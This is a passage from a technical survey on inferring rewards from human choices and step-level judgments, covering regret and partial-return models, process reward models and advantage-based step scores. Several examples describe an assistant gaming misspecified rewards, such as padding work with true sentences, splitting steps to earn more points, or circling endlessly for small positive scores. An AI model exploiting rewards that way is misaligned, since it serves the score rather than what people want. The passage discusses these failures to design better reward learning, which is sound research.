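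The usual reply is to assume something about the person's competence, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept it. They note that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Assuming that the person does better than chance is enough to exclude the reversed person in the example. The forgetful person requires a more specific assumption. A learner that has her rate of forgetting, 50%, can divide 44% by it to recover the 88%. It might measure that rate in a task where the reward is already known, perhaps because somebody pays her a fixed bonus for each check, but this assumes that she forgets equally often in both tasks.

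Another reply is to use other kinds of evidence. If someone shows her two finished attempts, one with a check and one without, she doesn't have to remember to check anything, and her verdict can show that she values the check. Verdicts are also behaviour, so the objection applies to them in principle, since a perverse judge could pick whatever she likes least. But it is often more plausible that people can recognise good work than that they can produce it. When the two kinds of evidence disagree, the learner at least finds out that one of its assumptions is wrong.

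### When the environment changes

Even a learner with the right model of a person's mistakes may infer a reward that fails in a new environment. Such a learner could not tell apart the two people who behaved identically where 80% of sources hold up, although one valued every check at 4 and the other at 6 or −4, depending on what it found. Skalse and colleagues prove that the possible error has no limit. For any set of average rewards assigned to the actions in the new environment, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives exactly those averages wherever the odds have changed.

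A tiny change in the share of sources that hold up can reverse whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose a check is worth 104 if the sources hold up and −396 if they don't. Its average value is 4 at 80%, as required, but −1 at 79%. Values this extreme are implausible, and limiting them helps. If both values must lie between −10 and 10, the average at 79% stays between about 3.8 and 4.1. But in a field where only 30% of sources hold up, the average could range from −4.75 to 7.75, so the learner still couldn't determine whether to check.

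The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action. If a learner can safely assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action, that assumption rules out this redistribution but not potential shaping.

### Watching in several environments

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data narrows down the reward further than using either alone, unless one source already contains all the information in the other. They find that most sources leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined as long as the environment stays the same, and suggest collecting data in several environments.

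In the field where 30% of sources hold up, the person who values every check at 4 still checks 88% of the time, but the other person checks only 38% of the time. Together, the two fields give the learner two equations, which it can solve exactly for the value of a check when the sources hold up and its value when they don't.

Amin and Singh study a learner that can design environments and watch a person act optimally in them. The learner first offers her choices between pairs of situations until it has found the best and the worst. It then applies the lottery method to her actions, letting her either stay in each remaining situation or gamble between the best and the worst. One environment can contain many of these choices, so the learner needs fewer than 30 environments for 1,000 situations and a precision of 1%. Unless she is indifferent to everything, the method determines her reward except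 for its unit and zero point.

They concede that nobody has such freedom in practice, so they also tested a learner that could only place walls in a maze of 100 cells. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. A person who walks through one cell to reach another may like both or only the second, and a new wall can force her to choose. With a single maze, even the best method's largest error on any cell averaged more than 5 points. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible worked well.

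Cao and colleagues prove that if β is known, a learner can determine a noisy person's reward up to a constant from their actions in two environments, or in one environment under two discount factors. The two environments or discount factors have to differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition for failure, which is that shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same new reward.

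Cancelled tasks can help distinguish some rewards but not others. Suppose the client cancels half of all tasks after the first step, and a cancellation is worth 0 to the person. If she values checking itself, its lead over skipping remains 4 and she still checks 88% of the time. If she values only the answers that follow a check, the lead drops to 2 and she checks 73% of the time. Cancellations don't reveal the shifted reward from the first example, because the shift affects checking and skipping equally. Letting her stop after the first step, again for 0, would reveal it. At β = 0.5, she would choose a short answer over stopping 82% of the time under the true reward and 62% under the shifted one.

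Cao and colleagues also warn that estimates become unstable when the environments are too similar. If the client cancelled only 1% of tasks, the predictions from the two explanations of her checking would differ by 0.2 percentage points, and the learner would need tens of thousands of observed choices to detect the difference.

A deadline can also help a learner infer a person's reward. On the last step, she has no later choices to plan for, so her behaviour shows more directly what she values at that moment. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment with a known end can determine the reward up to a constant. This requires that the reward not depend on the time, that the learner know the value of each final situation, and that her actions lead to a sufficiently varied mix of situations.

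The learner can watch different people instead of the same person twice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts in two environments, but both must have the same reward, so it doesn't cover people who weigh criteria differently. In Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), an assistant acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever its choice surprises her, she demonstrates what she would have done. The goal is to limit how often this happens.

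### When rules limit what she does

Rules can hide a preference that a person's choices would otherwise reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to the two actions worth 0 and 2, and add a safety rule that allows the better action at most 75% of the time. Without the rule, the person would take the better action 88% of the time, so she takes it as often as the rule allows. The log odds at 75% are 1.1, so a learner that ignores the rule infers a gap of 1.1 between the two rewards. A learner that accounts for the rule can infer only that the gap is at least 1.1. Neither learner can predict what she would do without the rule.

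They prove that, under the standard noise model, a learned reward is guaranteed to work for every small change in the transition probabilities and every setting of the constraints only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. Data from a single environment with more than one state cannot determine it that precisely if the learner considers every possible reward.

The learner can avoid this problem by considering fewer possible rewards. It might assume that only checks and short answers earn anything, and that each always earns the same amount. In the running example with β = 0.5 and no rule, the frequencies of 88% and 73% then determine the amounts to be 4 and 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this approach works if no combination of the listed features is equivalent to potential shaping or to the quantity that a rule limits. A budget that caps the number of checks would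 break this condition, because the number of checks is itself one of the features. The learner would have to watch her somewhere without the cap to find out how much a check is worth to her.

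## Fitting a reward to judgments on single steps

A learner that asks for judgments can show a person any step, including one that a rule forbids her to take, and ask what she thinks of it. It doesn't have to wait until she faces a choice. What her answer reveals depends on the question.

### Four questions about one step

Suppose a person asks an assistant to find out when a bridge opened. She values the right date at 10 points and a wrong one at 0. The assistant buys a newspaper article, which costs her 1 point, and accurately reports that the article gives the year as 1931. The purchase raises the chance of ending up with the right date from 50% to 70%. She would have sent the assistant to the city archive, which is free and would have raised the chance to 90%.

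| Question | What the answer measures | Answer for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step correct? | Validity | Yes, the article says 1931 |
| Does it bring success closer? | Change in the chance of success | Yes, by 20 percentage points |
| Is it what you would have done? | Advantage, measured against her own choice | No, it is 3 points worse |
| Do you approve of it in itself? | Immediate reward | No, it costs 1 point |

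The 3 points are the difference between the archive, worth 90% of 10, and the article, worth 70% of 10 minus its price.

Only approval of the step in itself is a reward in the sense used so far, a number that is summed over steps to give the return. Summing validity labels rewards an assistant for padding its work. If every correct statement earns a point, the assistant can keep raising its score by copying true sentences from the article.

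Changes in the chance of success don't have this problem. The intermediate chances cancel, as potentials do, which leaves the final result minus the chance at the start, so pointless steps earn nothing. But the sum leaves out the price of the article. The labels also belong to one particular assistant, since another that reads newspapers more critically might gain 30 percentage points from the same purchase. (A program can estimate these changes without a judge by letting the assistant finish the task many times from each point.)

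An advantage combines the reward for a step with the rewards the person expects to follow. A low score may therefore mean that she dislikes the step itself or that she thinks it will lead to a bad result.

If the only instruction to judges is to "rate this step", one judge may rate its validity and another their approval of it, in which case the average of their ratings measures neither.

### Comparing fragments

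A judge can also compare two fragments, meaning short stretches of consecutive steps from anywhere in an attempt. Suppose she considers only the rewards inside each fragment, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of freely chosen fragments then determine the exact reward for every step that can occur, leaving no ambiguity from potential shaping or a constant.

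This works because the learner can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. In the running example, with β = 0.5, the judge prefers a check to nothing 88% of the time, and a long answer to nothing 62% of the time. Under the shifted reward, those figures would be 95% and 38%. Comparing a step with nothing shows whether she mildly likes long answers or dislikes them, which exact scores for whole attempts could not show.

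Few people would know how to choose between a long answer and nothing at all. The learner can get the same information by comparing "check, long" with "check" alone, since the two differ only by the long answer. The fragments need to differ in length, but neither has to be empty. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens if the fragments must stay between a minimum and a maximum length.

As with whole attempts, the learner relies on the judge's errors to find out how large the rewards are. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of fragments always reveal the order of the step rewards and which are positive, zero or negative. In some tasks these comparisons reveal nothing more, while in others they determine the rewards completely except for the unit.

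### When all fragments have the same length

Studies often compare only fragments of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can go badly wrong. If a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal, any three steps on the way total −3, so a judge who adds up rewards splits her votes evenly between two such fragments. She would do the same if the robot gained 1 point per step, because each fragment would total 3. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals in an equal-length comparison by the same amount, so no number of these comparisons can reveal it.

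Yet the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose the robot can go straight to a goal 5 steps away or wander for 1,000 steps. With the penalty, its total reward is -5 if it goes straight there and -1,000 if it wanders, so it hurries. With the bonus, the totals are 5 and 1,000, so it never finishes. The constant is harmless only when all attempts from the same situation last equally long, as they do in the running example. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often force tasks to run for a fixed number of steps.

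A learner can avoid the problem by treating the robot as resting at the goal, with a reward of 0 per step, after it arrives. A fragment in which the robot arrives on the first step and rests for the next two steps totals −1 with the penalty and 1 with the bonus. One in which it keeps walking totals −3 or 3. The judge is in effect comparing one step with three, so at β = 0.5 she prefers the early arrival 73% of the time with the penalty but only 27% of the time with the bonus. Knox and colleagues found that, in grid worlds where attempts could end early, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically without a stopgap for this problem.

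Comparisons between fragments of a single step also don't reveal the discount factor. Suppose one action earns 3 now, and another earns nothing now but leads to 4 on the next step. The second action is better with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it worth 3.6, and worse with a discount factor of 0.5, which makes it worth 2. Single-step comparisons are the same under either discount factor, so the learner must get the discount factor from somewhere else.

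### Adding up rewards or grading decisions

So far the judge has added up the rewards inside each fragment and ignored everything else. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return, and doubt that people judge this way. Suppose the robot with the penalty takes two steps towards its goal in one fragment and two steps away from it in another. Both have a partial return of −2, but most people would prefer the first.

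Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how much a fragment loses compared with the best decisions. Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but each replaces the return with its own score S(σ) for a fragment σ:

Partial return: S(σ) = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Regret: S(σ) = −Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here V\*(s) is the value of situation s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in s. The term in brackets is the regret of one step, which is the advantage with its sign flipped. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other.

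When each action has only one possible result, the regrets of a fragment's steps add up to V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)). The robot that walks away from its goal gets a reward of −1 for each of its two steps and ends two steps further from the goal, so its regret is 4. The robot that walks towards the goal has a regret of 0. At β = 0.5, a judge who compares fragments by their regret prefers the second robot 88% of the time.

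The two models also differ when results depend on chance. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the partial return is high, but the regret is also high because buying the ticket was still a bad decision. For complete attempts that start from the same situation and involve no chance, the models predict the same preferences. The choice between them therefore matters more for step feedback than for outcome feedback.

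Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies. A fragment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action, so the judge ranks these fragments highest. Any reward that fits all her choices must rank the same fragments highest, and together they contain every best action in every situation. The proof doesn't assume a particular kind of noise, only that she prefers the fragment with lower regret more than half the time. It also holds when the learner does not know the discount factor.

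Partial return offers no such guarantee because, as in the example of the risky report, an error-free ranking of results doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. With a prize of 11 points, a judge who goes by regret prefers the risky action even if it loses; with a prize of 9, she prefers the safe action even if the risky one wins. The learner can infer from her choices which action to take, but only because she has already worked out the odds.

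The guarantee covers the best policies, not the reward itself. Potential shaping changes V\* and Q\* by the same amount in each situation, so it leaves every regret unchanged. The learner therefore can't tell from regret-based judgments whether the judge values checking itself or only the answers that follow a check. The learner could tell if she judged by partial return instead and it could compare fragments of different lengths.

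### Testing the two models on people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 by 10 grid. Each move lost 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. Entering a cell with a coin added 1 point, and entering one with a roadblock subtracted 1. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the trip. Participants learned these values in dollars and practised driving, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives.

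The researchers dropped 58 participants who scored poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 choices. They then measured how well each model predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to, using the average negative log of the probability it gave to what people chose. Lower scores are better, and guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to probabilities of about 54% and 57% for a typical choice. Regret therefore predicts people somewhat better, but neither model predicts them well.

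In a second analysis, of pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to choose the drive that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a fragment, even if regret is not exactly what they compute.

Knox and colleagues then fitted rewards to the choices. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The data favored partial return somewhat, because the researchers had collected a second round of pairs solely to improve its results. It did worse than driving at random when fitted to the first round alone.

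Participants applied values the researchers had taught them, and people may express their own tastes differently. The task also involved no chance, so the study could not show whether people rate a good decision poorly when bad luck spoils its result. The regret model takes more computation to fit because the learner has to keep estimating the best policy as the reward changes.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

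Most software for fitting comparisons assumes that people judge by partial return. If they judge by regret, the numbers it fits to single steps are advantages, but the software treats them as rewards. In the running example, it would assign a reward of 0 to checking and to short answers, −4 to skipping and −2 to long answers. Every attempt's return would then be exactly 7 points below its true return, so all policies would keep their ranking.

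*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that using exact advantages as rewards always preserves the best policies. The best action in each situation has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so no policy can earn a total above 0, and only the best policies reach 0. Training also becomes faster, because the reward indicates whether an action was a mistake immediately instead of only after its consequences.

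This doesn't hold when the environment changes. Under the house rule that forbids short answers but allows bare notes worth 0, a check would earn −2 if followed by a long answer and 0 if followed by notes. The assistant would hand in its notes, although the person prefers the long answer.

Fitted advantages are never exact, and small errors can cause serious problems in tasks that the agent can prolong. Suppose the learner estimates that the best action at each corner of a city block has an advantage of 0.1 instead of 0. If the agent treats these advantages as rewards, each lap around the block earns 0.4, so it circles forever. If the errors are negative, it ends the task as soon as it can, even if the person wanted it to keep patrolling. The 2023 paper tested this in 1,080 runs in small grid worlds with simulated judges. Treating the advantage as a reward gave different results from using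 it correctly in 75 runs, and the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop predicted whether they were better or worse in 73 of those.

The correct way to use the advantage is to take the action with the highest score in each situation, without summing scores across steps. An error that is the same for every score then has no effect. But if people do judge by partial return, the fitted scores are ordinary rewards, and an agent that always takes the highest one ignores later rewards. A learner that doesn't know how people judge can instead include the resting steps after the task ends. In the experiments, this moved the highest advantage in each situation closer to 0, but not all the way.

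The same distinction changes how to interpret the way developers have trained chatbots. In the methods that Knox and colleagues discuss, judges compare single replies, and training treats each reply as a complete task, even though a conversation has many turns. If the fitted numbers are rewards, this approach ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. If they are advantages, each number already includes that effect, and choosing the best reply one turn at a time is correct.

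### When the judge is wrong about what comes next

The regret model assumes that the judge knows which decisions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which she doesn't. A robot is looking for treasure in a grid, and its owner wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back in on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers a fragment in which the robot moves to the left edge over one in which it walks towards the treasure. A learner with a correct model of the grid that assumes she has the same model will infer that she values being at the left edge.

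One proposal is to score a fragment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(end), the value the judge expects from there on. The learner fits V along with the rewards, so her mistaken belief ends up in V and can be discarded. The learner can separate the rewards from V because fragments that end in the same situation share the same V, so a comparison between them depends only on the rewards. In chess, a person may keep preferring fragments in which her side captures the queen. A learner that fits V can attribute this to her belief that the capture helps her win, instead of inferring that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

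Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward and V together fit all her preferences between fragments, the reward ranks complete futures as she does. They assume that her preferences between fragments match her preferences between the futures she expects, and that she thinks a fragment's effects fade in the long run. The proof also uses comparisons between fragments that start in different situations. If all fragments started in the same situation, potential shaping could move value between the rewards and V without changing any comparison.

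Bootstrapped return is also the safer assumption when the learner doesn't know how people judge. If they judge by partial return, the learner can fit a V that is the same everywhere and still recover a suitable reward. If they judge by regret, the learner also succeeds, as long as both have correct beliefs about the task. But fitting partial return or regret to choices based on bootstrapped return generally gives the wrong reward.

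Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume something in between. Their judge adds up the rewards in a fragment and then estimates how the policy she is watching would continue. She extrapolates from what she has seen, so she doesn't have to know the best policy. Their method trains a policy directly from the comparisons without fitting a reward first. In simulated robot control and language-model training, it beat the alternatives in most settings, and its lead was larger on longer tasks. These results concern the training method, so they are only weak evidence about how people judge.

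Their analysis also suggests that fragments should be neither very short nor very long, and a small experiment supported this. After a very short fragment, the judge's score depends mostly on her guess about what will happen next. A very long fragment takes her more time to watch but still gives the learner only one score.

### Changing how people judge

A researcher can try to get people to follow a formula instead of looking for one that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery task. They first showed 39 participants the partial return of each drive and 43 others the regret, while 42 saw neither. Both groups' judgments moved towards the number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. This shows only that people can adapt, because displaying these numbers requires already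 knowing the reward.

Training people is more practical. The researchers taught ten participants to judge by partial return and ten by regret, and compared them with ten untrained participants. Both kinds of training got people to follow the intended model. Rewards fitted to the regret group's choices led to nearly optimal driving more often than rewards fitted to the untrained group's choices. Training in partial return did not bring the same benefit, so getting people to follow a model does not guarantee a better reward.

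When the researchers trained people on the delivery task and then tested them on a different task with a spaceship, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not. Participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect these participants were tired. Whether training carries over matters because real projects would have to train judges on a practice task whose reward is known.

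Changing only the question is the easiest method, but it worked less reliably, with a significant effect for some models in some settings and not in others. A clear question still helps, but the person running the project should check how judges understood it, for example by including pairs from a practice task on which the models disagree. If judges prefer the robot that walks towards its goal over the one that walks away, they are not just adding up the rewards they have seen.

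Tasks that involve chance need a further check. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a van that enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. A judge who goes by regret considers whether entering was wise. Another judge might go by the change in expected return, and so credit the van for a lucky exit. These two ways of judging gave the same answers in the delivery task because it involved no chance.

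### How step labels go wrong

Even when every judge answers the same question, step labels can still contain errors, for example because judges disagree about where a step begins. One judge might treat a source check as a single step, while another counts three: opening the source, finding the passage and comparing it with the claim. If every good step earns 1 point, the check earns 1 point from the first judge and 3 from the second. An assistant trained on the second judge's labels would earn more points by splitting its work into smaller steps.

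With this error, labellers agree poorly on numbered steps but well on passages of text. Marking the step boundaries before labelling starts removes the disagreement, but the assistant still has an incentive to write more steps. Labelling each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids both problems, because the labels add up to the same total however many steps the attempt is divided into.

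A judge who knows the final result may let it influence her labels for the steps before it. To test for this, the learner can show each judge the same opening with either a correct ending, a wrong one or none. Suppose judges approve of the opening 80% of the time when the ending is correct and 50% when it is wrong. Much of the information in the step labels then duplicates the outcome label. Hiding the ending prevents this, but seeing a wrong answer sometimes alerts a judge to a real mistake she had overlooked. One compromise is to collect one label before she sees the ending and another afterwards, and have someone review the steps where she changed her mind.

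Labels after the first error are ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose an assistant writes that 12 × 15 is 170, when it is 180, and then adds 20 to get 190. The addition is valid, but it doesn't help reach the right answer, and the judge would have gone back to fix the multiplication. If judges agree well up to the first error and poorly after it, they are probably answering different questions. The annotators of PRM800K, a large collection of step labels for solutions to math problems, stopped at the first mistake. This avoids the ambiguity but provides no labels on how to recover from a mistake. If recovery matters, the judge can label each later step twice, once for whether it follows from the line before and once for whether it helps repair the error.

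Judges may also mark down methods they don't know. Knox and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true where they have less expertise. Suppose an assistant verifies a figure with a statistical test the judge has never seen, and she marks the step as wrong. The learner would infer that she dislikes the test itself, and the assistant would stop using it. More labels from judges with the same background would repeat the mistake, and high agreement among them would make it look like a reliable finding.

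To find such errors, the learner can look for steps with low marks in attempts that reached the right answer, and check whether the same method keeps appearing. A right answer can also come from luck, so a specialist should review those steps before anyone changes the labels. Letting judges answer "can't tell" also helps. Knox and colleagues offered that option in the delivery study and left those answers out of the analysis, but a project with access to specialists could pass the steps on to them. The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Is it what you would have done?" counts against every unfamiliar method, even a good one, whereas asking "Is this step correct?" allows a judge to approve of a method she would not have chosen.

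## Turning final results into step scores

Human judgments of individual steps are expensive and contain errors, so many developers compute a score for every step from labels on the final results alone. Those labels come from people or from a program that compares each answer with a known solution. The computation adds no information about what people want beyond what the labels contain, and some methods of computing the scores favour the wrong policy even when every label is accurate.

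### Finishing the task from each point

The most direct way to score a step is to complete the solution several times from that point and count how often the final answer is right. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to maths problems. A language model wrote eight continuations from every step, and a program compared their final answers with the known one. A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model on the hard labels, which suited a standard language-model pipeline. The trained model could then score new solutions without further continuations.

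In the bridge example, buying the newspaper article raised the chance of ending up with the right date from 50% to 70%. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 99.6% of the time before the purchase and more than 99.9% of the time after it, so the hard label is nearly always 1 at both points. It mainly identifies steps that leave the assistant almost no chance of success. The soft label reflects the difference between 50% and 70%, but it is noisy. With eight continuations at each point, there would be fewer successes after the purchase than before it 14% of the time.

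Neither label measures whether a step is correct. If an assistant writes 12 × 15 = 170 but corrects the mistake in one of its eight continuations and reaches the right answer, the faulty step gets a hard label of 1. A correct step gets a 0 if the model writing the continuations is too weak to reach the right answer from it.

Wang and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem, rating each solution by its lowest step score. On 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, this gave the right answer 44.5% to 47.0% of the time, depending on which model had written the solutions. Picking with an outcome reward model gave the right answer 40.4% to 45.3% of the time. On easier word problems, the gain from using step scores was at most 1.4 percentage points. Both reward models relied on the same known answers, so scoring steps made better use of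 that information, but it required eight extra continuations per step.

They also used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. One model's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the only reward came at the end. In this use the learner adds up the step scores, which can cause problems.

### Rewarding the level or the change

The success rate after a step estimates the step's Q-value under the policy that writes the continuations. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding a step by its advantage instead, which is the change in expected success that the step causes. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy is a sound step reward, whereas the Q-value can lead to the wrong policy.

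Suppose an assistant first chooses between X and Y. X leads to a result worth 0.6 whatever the assistant does next. Y leads to 0.7 or 0, depending on the assistant's second choice. The reference policy, which supplies the continuations, always chooses each option with equal probability. Its expected result is 0.6 after X, 0.35 after Y and 0.475 at the start.

| Attempt | Result | Q-values | Sum | Advantages | Sum |
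|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then either choice | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.125, 0 | 0.125 |
| Y, then the better choice | 0.7 | 0.35, 0.7 | 1.05 | −0.125, 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Y, then the worse choice | 0 | 0.35, 0 | 0.35 | −0.125, −0.35 | −0.475 |

An assistant that maximises the summed Q-values chooses X, although Y followed by the better choice gives a better result. Y scores low because the reference policy makes the worse choice after it half the time, and the assistant cannot make up for that low score by choosing well afterwards. It can if it maximises the summed advantages instead, because they equal the final result minus 0.475. Using advantages as step scores is potential shaping, with the reference policy's expected result as the potential.

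Jia and colleagues state the general rule for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and μ is the reference policy, then the expected sum of μ's advantages under π is

J(π) − J(μ)

The second term is the same for every π, so it doesn't change how policies rank, even if μ is a poor policy. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample to using Q-values, μ always makes the wrong choice after the better first step. With summed Q-values, the assistant then loses a third of the best possible return, but with summed advantages it still finds the best policy.

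A sound reference policy may still be useless. If it never succeeds, its expected result stays at 0 until the end, so the last step gets the entire result as its score. The learner then gets no more guidance than an outcome label would give. Step scores add guidance only if the reference policy succeeds more often from some points than from others.

Q-values cause no problems when the learner only compares actions in the same situation, because there they differ from advantages by a constant. The developers can also fix the problem in the example by recomputing the scores with a reference policy that has learned to choose well after Y, which raises Y's first score to 0.7. However, an assistant that has learned to choose X gets little practice at what to do after Y.

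The guarantee for advantages assumes that the estimates are accurate. If e is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fitted advantages, Jia and colleagues prove that the loss is at most about 2H√C·e, plus any shortfall of the training itself. H is the number of steps, and C is the largest ratio between how often some policy takes a step and how often the sample contains it. With ten steps, a C of 4 and an error of only 0.01, the limit is 0.4, on a scale where success is worth 1. The difference between two success rates, each estimated from eight continuations, can have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so a model that learns from such differences has to average over a great many steps.

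*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training a small model on tasks that involve a series of images. A program tracked which subgoals the model had completed with valid evidence. When the researchers rewarded the change in the share of completed subgoals, the model fully completed 25.8% of 500 test tasks. When they rewarded the share itself at every step, it completed 22.6%. The 95% interval for the difference, 1.0 to 5.6 points, accounts for the choice of test tasks but not for random variation in training. On 200 further tasks, the figures were 15.5% and 12.0%.

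Rewarding the level of progress at each step rewards a completed subgoal again at every later step. In a ten-step attempt, a subgoal completed at the second step earns its reward nine times, while the final answer earns its reward once. A model that Chen and colleagues trained without any progress reward completed 23.8% of the 500 tasks, six more tasks than the model rewarded for the level. Rewarding the level may therefore have been worse than giving no progress reward, although a gap this small could be chance. The experiment supports the theory only by analogy, because it measured progress as a count of subgoals rather than as an expected result under a reference policy.

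### Reading step scores off a trained model

Continuations are expensive, since a model has to finish the task again from every step. A cheaper method starts with a reference language model and trains a copy of it on results alone, until the sum

α Σₜ log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

matches the labels on whole attempts up to a constant. Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference model give to each step, and α sets the scale. Each term then serves as the score of one step, and it is positive if training has made that step more likely. Yuan and colleagues proposed this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). PRIME, which Cui and colleagues published in 2025, keeps updating the scoring model on new results while the assistant trains.

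The method relies on a known property of such models. Consider a policy that maximises its return minus a penalty, scaled by α, for departing from the reference model. Jia and colleagues note that if each action has only one possible outcome, this policy gives each attempt a probability proportional to π_ref(τ) exp(r(τ)/α). Taking logarithms shows that the terms along an attempt add up to its return minus a constant. Like an advantage, each term is the change in value from one situation to the next, but this value gives more weight to the best continuations.

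In the example with X and Y, an α of 0.1 gives X a score of −0.017 and Y a score of 0.014. Y's ordinary advantage was negative because the reference policy makes the worse second choice after Y half the time. With these scores, the result of 0.7 dominates the average, so Y scores higher than X at the first step. The better second choice adds another 0.069. In every attempt, the scores add up to the result minus 0.617.

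Exact results leave the step rewards undetermined, but they determine each of these scores, because a model's probabilities in each situation must add up to 1 and only one way of splitting the totals satisfies this. This requirement comes from the format of the scores, not from the person, so it adds no information about which steps she values.

### Deleting a step and replaying the rest

Some steps make no difference to the result, such as a detour that the assistant later reverses. To find them, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use a program that goes through a successful attempt from first step to last. At each step, it works out which later actions would become impossible without that step, deletes the step and those actions, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the program counts everything it deleted as redundant and leaves it out from then on. If the task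 fails, it counts the current step as necessary.

Earlier deletions stay in force, which can change whether a later step is necessary. In one example, an assistant goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Deleting only the return makes the task fail, because the assistant is still in the bathroom. Once the program has deleted the trip to the bathroom, the return is redundant too. The order of deletion can also determine which of two equivalent steps is kept. If the assistant picks up two keys and either would open the door, the program deletes the first pickup and then finds the second necessary.

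The test works only if the attempt succeeded, a program can reset the environment, and the action being tested changes something in that environment. A recorded action can be replayed without the knowledge that led the assistant to choose it, so deleting a step that only gathered information would never break the replay, even if the assistant had needed that step. Wen and colleagues mark all such steps as necessary without testing them. A source check would probably be one of these steps, so it would be marked necessary whether or not it was useful.

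Wen and colleagues train a second model on the labels to judge the steps of new attempts, and they reduce a successful attempt's reward in proportion to its share of redundant steps. This can penalise sensible precautions, such as making a backup before a risky edit. The backup changes the environment, and whenever the edit goes well, the replay succeeds without the backup, so the step counts as redundant. The backup's advantage would still be positive, because advantage is averaged over outcomes that include the edit going badly.

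### When the record leaves something out

For a maths solution, the text so far contains nearly everything that affects what happens next. When an assistant browses websites or edits files, what happens next also depends on things the record may omit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) proves that in such cases, a record of text, actions and results may not even show whether a step helps or harms.

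In the proof, a hidden condition holds half the time, the assistant takes a certain action exactly when the condition holds, and the result is always good. For example, a browser might display a warning that the log does not record. The assistant reloads the page whenever it sees the warning and otherwise carries on, and every attempt succeeds. The table shows two sets of facts, either of which would produce this log, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

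| | Warning, reload (happens) | Warning, no reload | No warning, reload | No warning, no reload (happens) | Effect of reloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reloading helps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +½ |
| Reloading harms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

In the first case, always reloading would succeed every time and never reloading would succeed half the time. In the second case, these rates are reversed. The log is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish them, and more attempts by the same assistant would not help.

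Experiments can estimate a step's effect. Zhang proves that if a developer restores the exact situation before a step, tries the step and an alternative, and continues in the same way after each, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of that effect. The estimate depends on the alternative and on how the assistant continues, so the effect of reloading compared with waiting is a different quantity from the effect of reloading compared with leaving the site. Feeding the text back into the model is not enough to restore the situation, because it does not return a website to its earlier state. Zhang had two researchers classify 42 published methods, and only 10 explicitly dealt with hidden conditions of this kind.

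### Comparing computed blame with a judge

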